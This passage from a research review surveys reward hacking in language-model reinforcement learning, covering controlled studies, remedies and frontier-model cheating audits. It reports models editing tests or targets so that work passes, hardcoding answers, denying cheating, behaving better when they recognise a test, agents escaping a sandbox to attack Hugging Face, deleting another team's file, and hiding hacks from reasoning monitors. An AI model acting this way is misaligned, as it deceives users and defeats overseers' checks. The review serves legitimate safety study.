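In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied faults that came with a widely used set of short Python tasks, MBPP, rather than faults planted in the verifiers as above. Each task has about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and with the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds, 400 steps and no KL penalty in each set. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses and the largest loss that would count as harmless before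 running the comparison.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests did. Models trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower on new tasks than those trained with the extra tests, when both were graded with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set. The share of rewards going to false positives did not rise during training.

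Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The others failed because of something outside the program, such as a defective extra test or a time limit. The leaky tests therefore did reward real bugs, but training did not make those bugs more common.

Zhang favours the explanation that training selected errors the model was already making. Samples from untrained models contained the same wrong outputs, and on 9 of 11 persistent faults these outputs made up at least as large a share of the false positives before training as after. The fault that produced the most wrong programs produced 55, all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. This part of the analysis was exploratory, unlike the comparison on new tasks. In a preregistered extension to 800 steps with two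 other small models, the false positives again did not grow, although the experiment would probably have missed a four-point rise for one of the models.

These results are compatible with the collapse under the "python" fault because the errors differ in breadth. Writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a wrong program for one MBPP task passes only that task's tests, so what the model learns from the reward doesn't carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues found that their small network amplified wrong answers accepted on every problem and suppressed those accepted on only one. They propose this difference in breadth as a reason why studies of verifier errors disagree, but have not tested the explanation on the larger models. It also does not fit perfectly, since Zhang's false positives persisted while Li's narrow errors shrank. Zhang's models were also small and the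 training short.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task with a broad exploit and an exact true reward. The model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It receives a problem file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, which the model can achieve by editing the test, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

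One problem gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. A model that could not solve it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another model rewrote the test so that it always passed.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack and the other six improved at the arithmetic. The researchers then gave those six supervised training, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed its test, including fewer than 200 (1.2%) that passed by cheating, which nobody had asked o4-mini to do.

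After this preparation, two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and reached rates of 80% to 90% during training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked 96% of problems in the final test. The other four hacked little or not at all. With a higher proportion of cheating examples, small models that had hacked little or not at all also began to hack often. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% with the original examples but reached about 80% when 5% or more of a set of 2,000 examples showed cheating.

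The examples also influenced how models hacked. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B model almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered hacking by itself always changed the target. Both models that collapsed after preparation were trained with LoRA at rank 128, so restricting updates to that rank did not prevent collapse.

Training on this one task also changed how the models behaved on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models programming problems from HumanEval, showed them up to three tests for each, and measured the share of passing programs that cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose from 3% to 38%. In one case, the model was asked for a program that finds a number's largest divisor other than itself, and the only tests were for 3 and 7. It wrote a program that always returns 1, which passes both tests because 3 and 7 are prime.

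### Comparing remedies

Only seven of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Countdown-Code offers the widest comparison, but only on one model, the most susceptible. "Inoculation prompting" means telling the model during training that it may use the loophole, and removing that instruction afterwards.

| Remedy | Hacking rate | True reward | Information needed |
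|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final test | Collapsed | None |
| Mild ban in the prompt | Below 20% | About 0.4 | The exploit |
| Strict ban in the prompt | Below 20% | 0 | The exploit |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none without the instruction | Fell, then partly recovered | The exploit |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising | A detector, on every attempt |
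| Filtering the examples | Near zero | About 0.78 | The true reward of each example, once |

Filtering out the cheating examples before supervised training gave the best result on both measures. It requires the true reward, but only once and on a fixed set of examples. It can't help with models that discover the exploit by themselves, as two of the eight did.

The penalty reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more. The formula for group-relative advantage partly explains this and shows a weakness. The table ignores the small extra reward for correct formatting.

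| Group of four | Penalty p | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hack, correct answer, two failures | 0.25 | +0.70 |
| Hack, correct answer, two failures | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Hack, three failures | 0.75 | +1.73 |

In the last row, the hack gets a reward of only 0.25, but dividing by the standard deviation restores its full advantage. So on problems the model can't solve, a penalty below 1 doesn't change how strongly a hack is reinforced. The penalty works only if the model already gets some answers right.

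A program can detect every hack in Countdown-Code without knowing the right answer, because each one edits something that should stay fixed and so shows up when the files are compared before and after. Where such a detector exists, penalising the hacks it finds is an attractive remedy, and the effect carried over to other tasks. With the largest penalty, the cheating rate on HumanEval was 15% instead of 38%. But the wrong programs in Zhang's study were honest-looking attempts that altered no files, so a tampering detector would have missed all of them.

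Another approach is to look for signs of hacking inside the network. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked its use of shortcuts. Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of attempts that scored high on it. The hacking rate of a small Phi model fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the share of programming problems it solved rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%, so suppressing the exploit was not enough for the model to learn the task.

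### Reference penalties, learning rates and exploration

A KL penalty needs neither the true reward nor a detector, and its effect on false positives is easy to calculate when the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects 50% of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of both kinds of accepted answer by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, correct answers have a probability of 70% and accepted errors 18%. Accepted errors are more common than before training, but they still make up one fifth of all accepted answers, and this share is the same at any penalty strength.

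Whether a KL penalty helps depends on what training would have done without it. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, training suppressed narrow errors, but a KL penalty of strength 0.3 cancelled this effect and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Where training amplifies a shared error, the penalty should help by keeping the model closer to the reference.

The learning rate had a larger effect when every problem accepted the same wrong answer. Tripling the usual rate made that answer far more common, while cutting the rate to about a third reduced its share of the accepted answers by 5 percentage points on average. The verifier's reward ended at 0.997 or higher at all three rates, so a designer watching it would have seen almost no difference. Slow training was an easy safeguard here, but the network had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a large model.

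There is less evidence on exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* used the model's own confidence as the reward instead of a verifier. Results were similarly poor whether 8, 12 or 16 answers were sampled per problem, and whether sampling was more or less random. Gupta and Joshi's review includes one entropy-based regulariser, which its developers tested against randomly corrupted labels, not against an exploit.

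### Checking some of the answers

None of these settings gives the training algorithm information about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor can't be used to identify them from the training record either, for the same reason that a regulariser can't be guaranteed to remove only the errors. They propose auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct each update. In their experiments, which included one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

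Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler use of the true reward, replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier at one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the damage from faults that had caused a plateau. With the "python" fault, the model still collapsed at that rate, and preventing collapse required the exact verifier at every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning.

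A designer can also repair the verifier. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted errors. One stopped the verifier from accepting the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, and the other stopped it from accepting a different wrong answer on each problem. The first led to an accuracy of 98.7% and the second to 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. Zhang found that 16 programs per task, sampled before training, predicted fairly well where false positives would earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives.

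For tasks without exact tests, a better judge may reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the judge was weak, a panel of other models rejected a growing share of the medical criteria it newly credited, from 39% to 65% over the course of training. A stronger judge reduced the problem but still wrongly credited some new criteria throughout training.

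## What developers and evaluators observe in frontier models

Most experiments described so far used small models and tasks with a known true reward. Çağatan and Zhao note that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered only after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. Outside evaluators can count how often these systems cheat, but the count depends on which runs they read, what they call cheating and what they tell the model.

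### Counts from 2025 and 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early account that concentrates on OpenAI's o3. METR looked for runs with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and read them by hand. After finding reward hacking in three families of tasks, it read every o3 run in those families and found far more cases, many of which the search for high scores had missed. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and concluded that the problem was not specific to one model or developer.

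By mid-2026 evaluators were auditing whole sets of runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test by the security company Dreadnode of 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs, one for each combination. With the plain prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the evaluation's own files. The success rate was 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were counted as failures.

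Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits. NIST, the US standards institute, had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a similar benchmark, and a study called Meerkat had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different denominators. Of the 506 runs with the plain prompt, about 210 passed, about 78 of them by cheating. Cheating runs were therefore 37% of passes, which can be compared with Meerkat's 3.4%, and 15% of all runs, which is the better comparison with NIST's 0.3%. Both rates are much higher than the earlier ones.

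The other two prompts told the models not to cheat. The stricter one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. An instruction seemed to increase cheating in four models, though with 23 runs per model and prompt, a small increase could be due to chance.

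The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

Results published in December 2026 look much better for some developers. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers don't train on them. The table combines these figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

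| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

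Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, for about 125 runs per model, so 0.8% is about one run. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the top few models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so this was more a harmful side effect than a trick to fool a scorer. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

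### Different rates for the same model

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a set of honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and its Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test.

peralice then took one honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line changed it only from 57% to 53%.

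Fable 5.2 may behave better when it knows it is being watched. It may also take the line as information about the task, since a behaviour benchmark presumably rewards good behaviour. Either way, a low rate on tests it can recognise may overstate how honestly it behaves elsewhere. On an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored its solution to the test data. peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

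Other agents' behaviour can change the rate of cheating even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

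The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Nobody retrained the models between these conditions. A hacking rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and two evaluators can correctly measure very different rates for the same model.

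### Deciding what counts as cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways to detect hacks on programming tasks where an agent could easily write the expected answers into its program or edit the test files. The detectors were tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

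Ambiguous cases are harder to judge. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and language-model judges potentially unreliable, and so plants hacks that a program can detect automatically. This gives a dependable count of the planted hacks but leaves out any other exploits. Human readers can also wrongly dismiss a grader's flag. peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, and only later noticed that the model had described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code.

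A chess experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on a task's wording. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra was told in the prompt that the test measured "your ability to play chess", and only a win against a strong opponent scored a point. The chess engine Stockfish was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

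Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, and tried several clarifications, none of which mentioned engines or prohibited tools.

| Wording | Games with the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" (original) | 20 of 20 |
| A linked paragraph defining "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| A linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
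| A linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small. At 95% confidence, zero games out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but 20 out of 20 implies a rate of at least 86%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Hoang found the short wordings by trying 41 prompts three times each, then tested the best five in ten new games each, so the lower rates are not just lucky results from the search.

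With the full definition, Astra lost all five games and scored nothing, though the engine was still available. A model set on winning by any means would have used the engine, so this result supports Hoang's view that Astra misread the rule in the original test rather than knowingly breaking it. Astra's failure to mention the engine is some evidence against that view. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that users need to know in advance whether a model will do what they intend, and can't try 41 wordings first. Whether or not Astra misread the rule, this objection matters in practice, and the original games were reward hacking under the definition used here.

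The same doubt applies to some of Dreadnode's results. A model that searches the web for a solution under the plain prompt may not know that the search is forbidden. The strictest prompt forbids it, so the 8.5% under that prompt is better evidence of deliberate cheating than the original 33.0%.

### Reports from users

Evaluations cover tasks designed as tests, so the main evidence about ordinary use is complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, from sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. It rated about 79% of all the reports as minor or negligible in harm and 3.4% as severe.

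The 6.0% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many AI agent sessions there were in total. The 217 reports would imply a rate of about 0.02% if there were a million sessions, and a rate a thousand times lower if there were a billion. The reports are unverified, and most hacks probably go unreported, especially those that users don't notice. Reports could rise from one month to the next because models are behaving worse, more people are using them or more people are complaining.

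According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, posted over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

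### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can see more than outside evaluators, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Models often mention a shortcut there before taking it, so developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks during training. Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

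The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training,

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,
- features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, and
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

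The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, which doesn't show that the model hacked less, or even that it hacked openly 61% less often. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while open ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would see a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

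The penalty added a second proxy to the task score, using the absence of suspicious words as a stand-in for honest work. If a hack earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning a hack incurs a penalty of 0.8, then an open hack earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but a silent hack still earns 1. Silence was also easy to reach in training, because the model already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, and staying silent works on any task. Theory suggests that a supervised regulariser does little against such a broad and reachable exploit.

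In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% increase, which might have happened during training anyway. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The model has less to gain from silence when the penalty is on the hack itself, as in Countdown-Code, where a penalty based on checking for altered files lowered cheating.

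### The KL penalty in practice, and the causes of lower rates

The KL penalty was once standard in training language models on human preferences, and the original GRPO included one. Some developers have since dropped it for tasks with automatic checks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the 2025 recipes for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. Its reasons for dropping the penalty are that it slows training and may not improve the result, and it cites Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like early stopping.

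Those reasons are about the drawbacks of the penalty, and they are most persuasive when the verifier is accurate. According to the paper, dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge, as its test with a weak judge showed. Two recipes from 2025 are also a poor guide to how developers trained the frontier models of late 2026.

Developers describe only in general terms how they reduced hacking. NIST notes that they report efforts to detect and prevent it while training models on coding tasks, and to evaluate and reduce it in released models. These efforts could include repairing faulty tests, filtering examples, penalising detected hacks or changing a regulariser. In Gray Swan's results, the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. One or more of these measures could have contributed, as could improvements in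 the models' understanding of what users want or in their ability to recognise when they are being tested.

Comparing developers doesn't isolate the cause either, because their models differ in data, size and rewards as well as in regularisation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found exploit rates from 0% upwards among 13 frontier models, comes closer by comparing sibling models. But siblings differ by a whole course of training, of which the regulariser is only one setting. To measure the effect of a KL penalty on a frontier model, a developer would have to train two copies from the same starting point, with and without the penalty, and test both for hacks that neither the reward nor the penalty could detect. Google's two runs with visible and hidden reasoning show that developers can make such comparisons, at least on a small scale.
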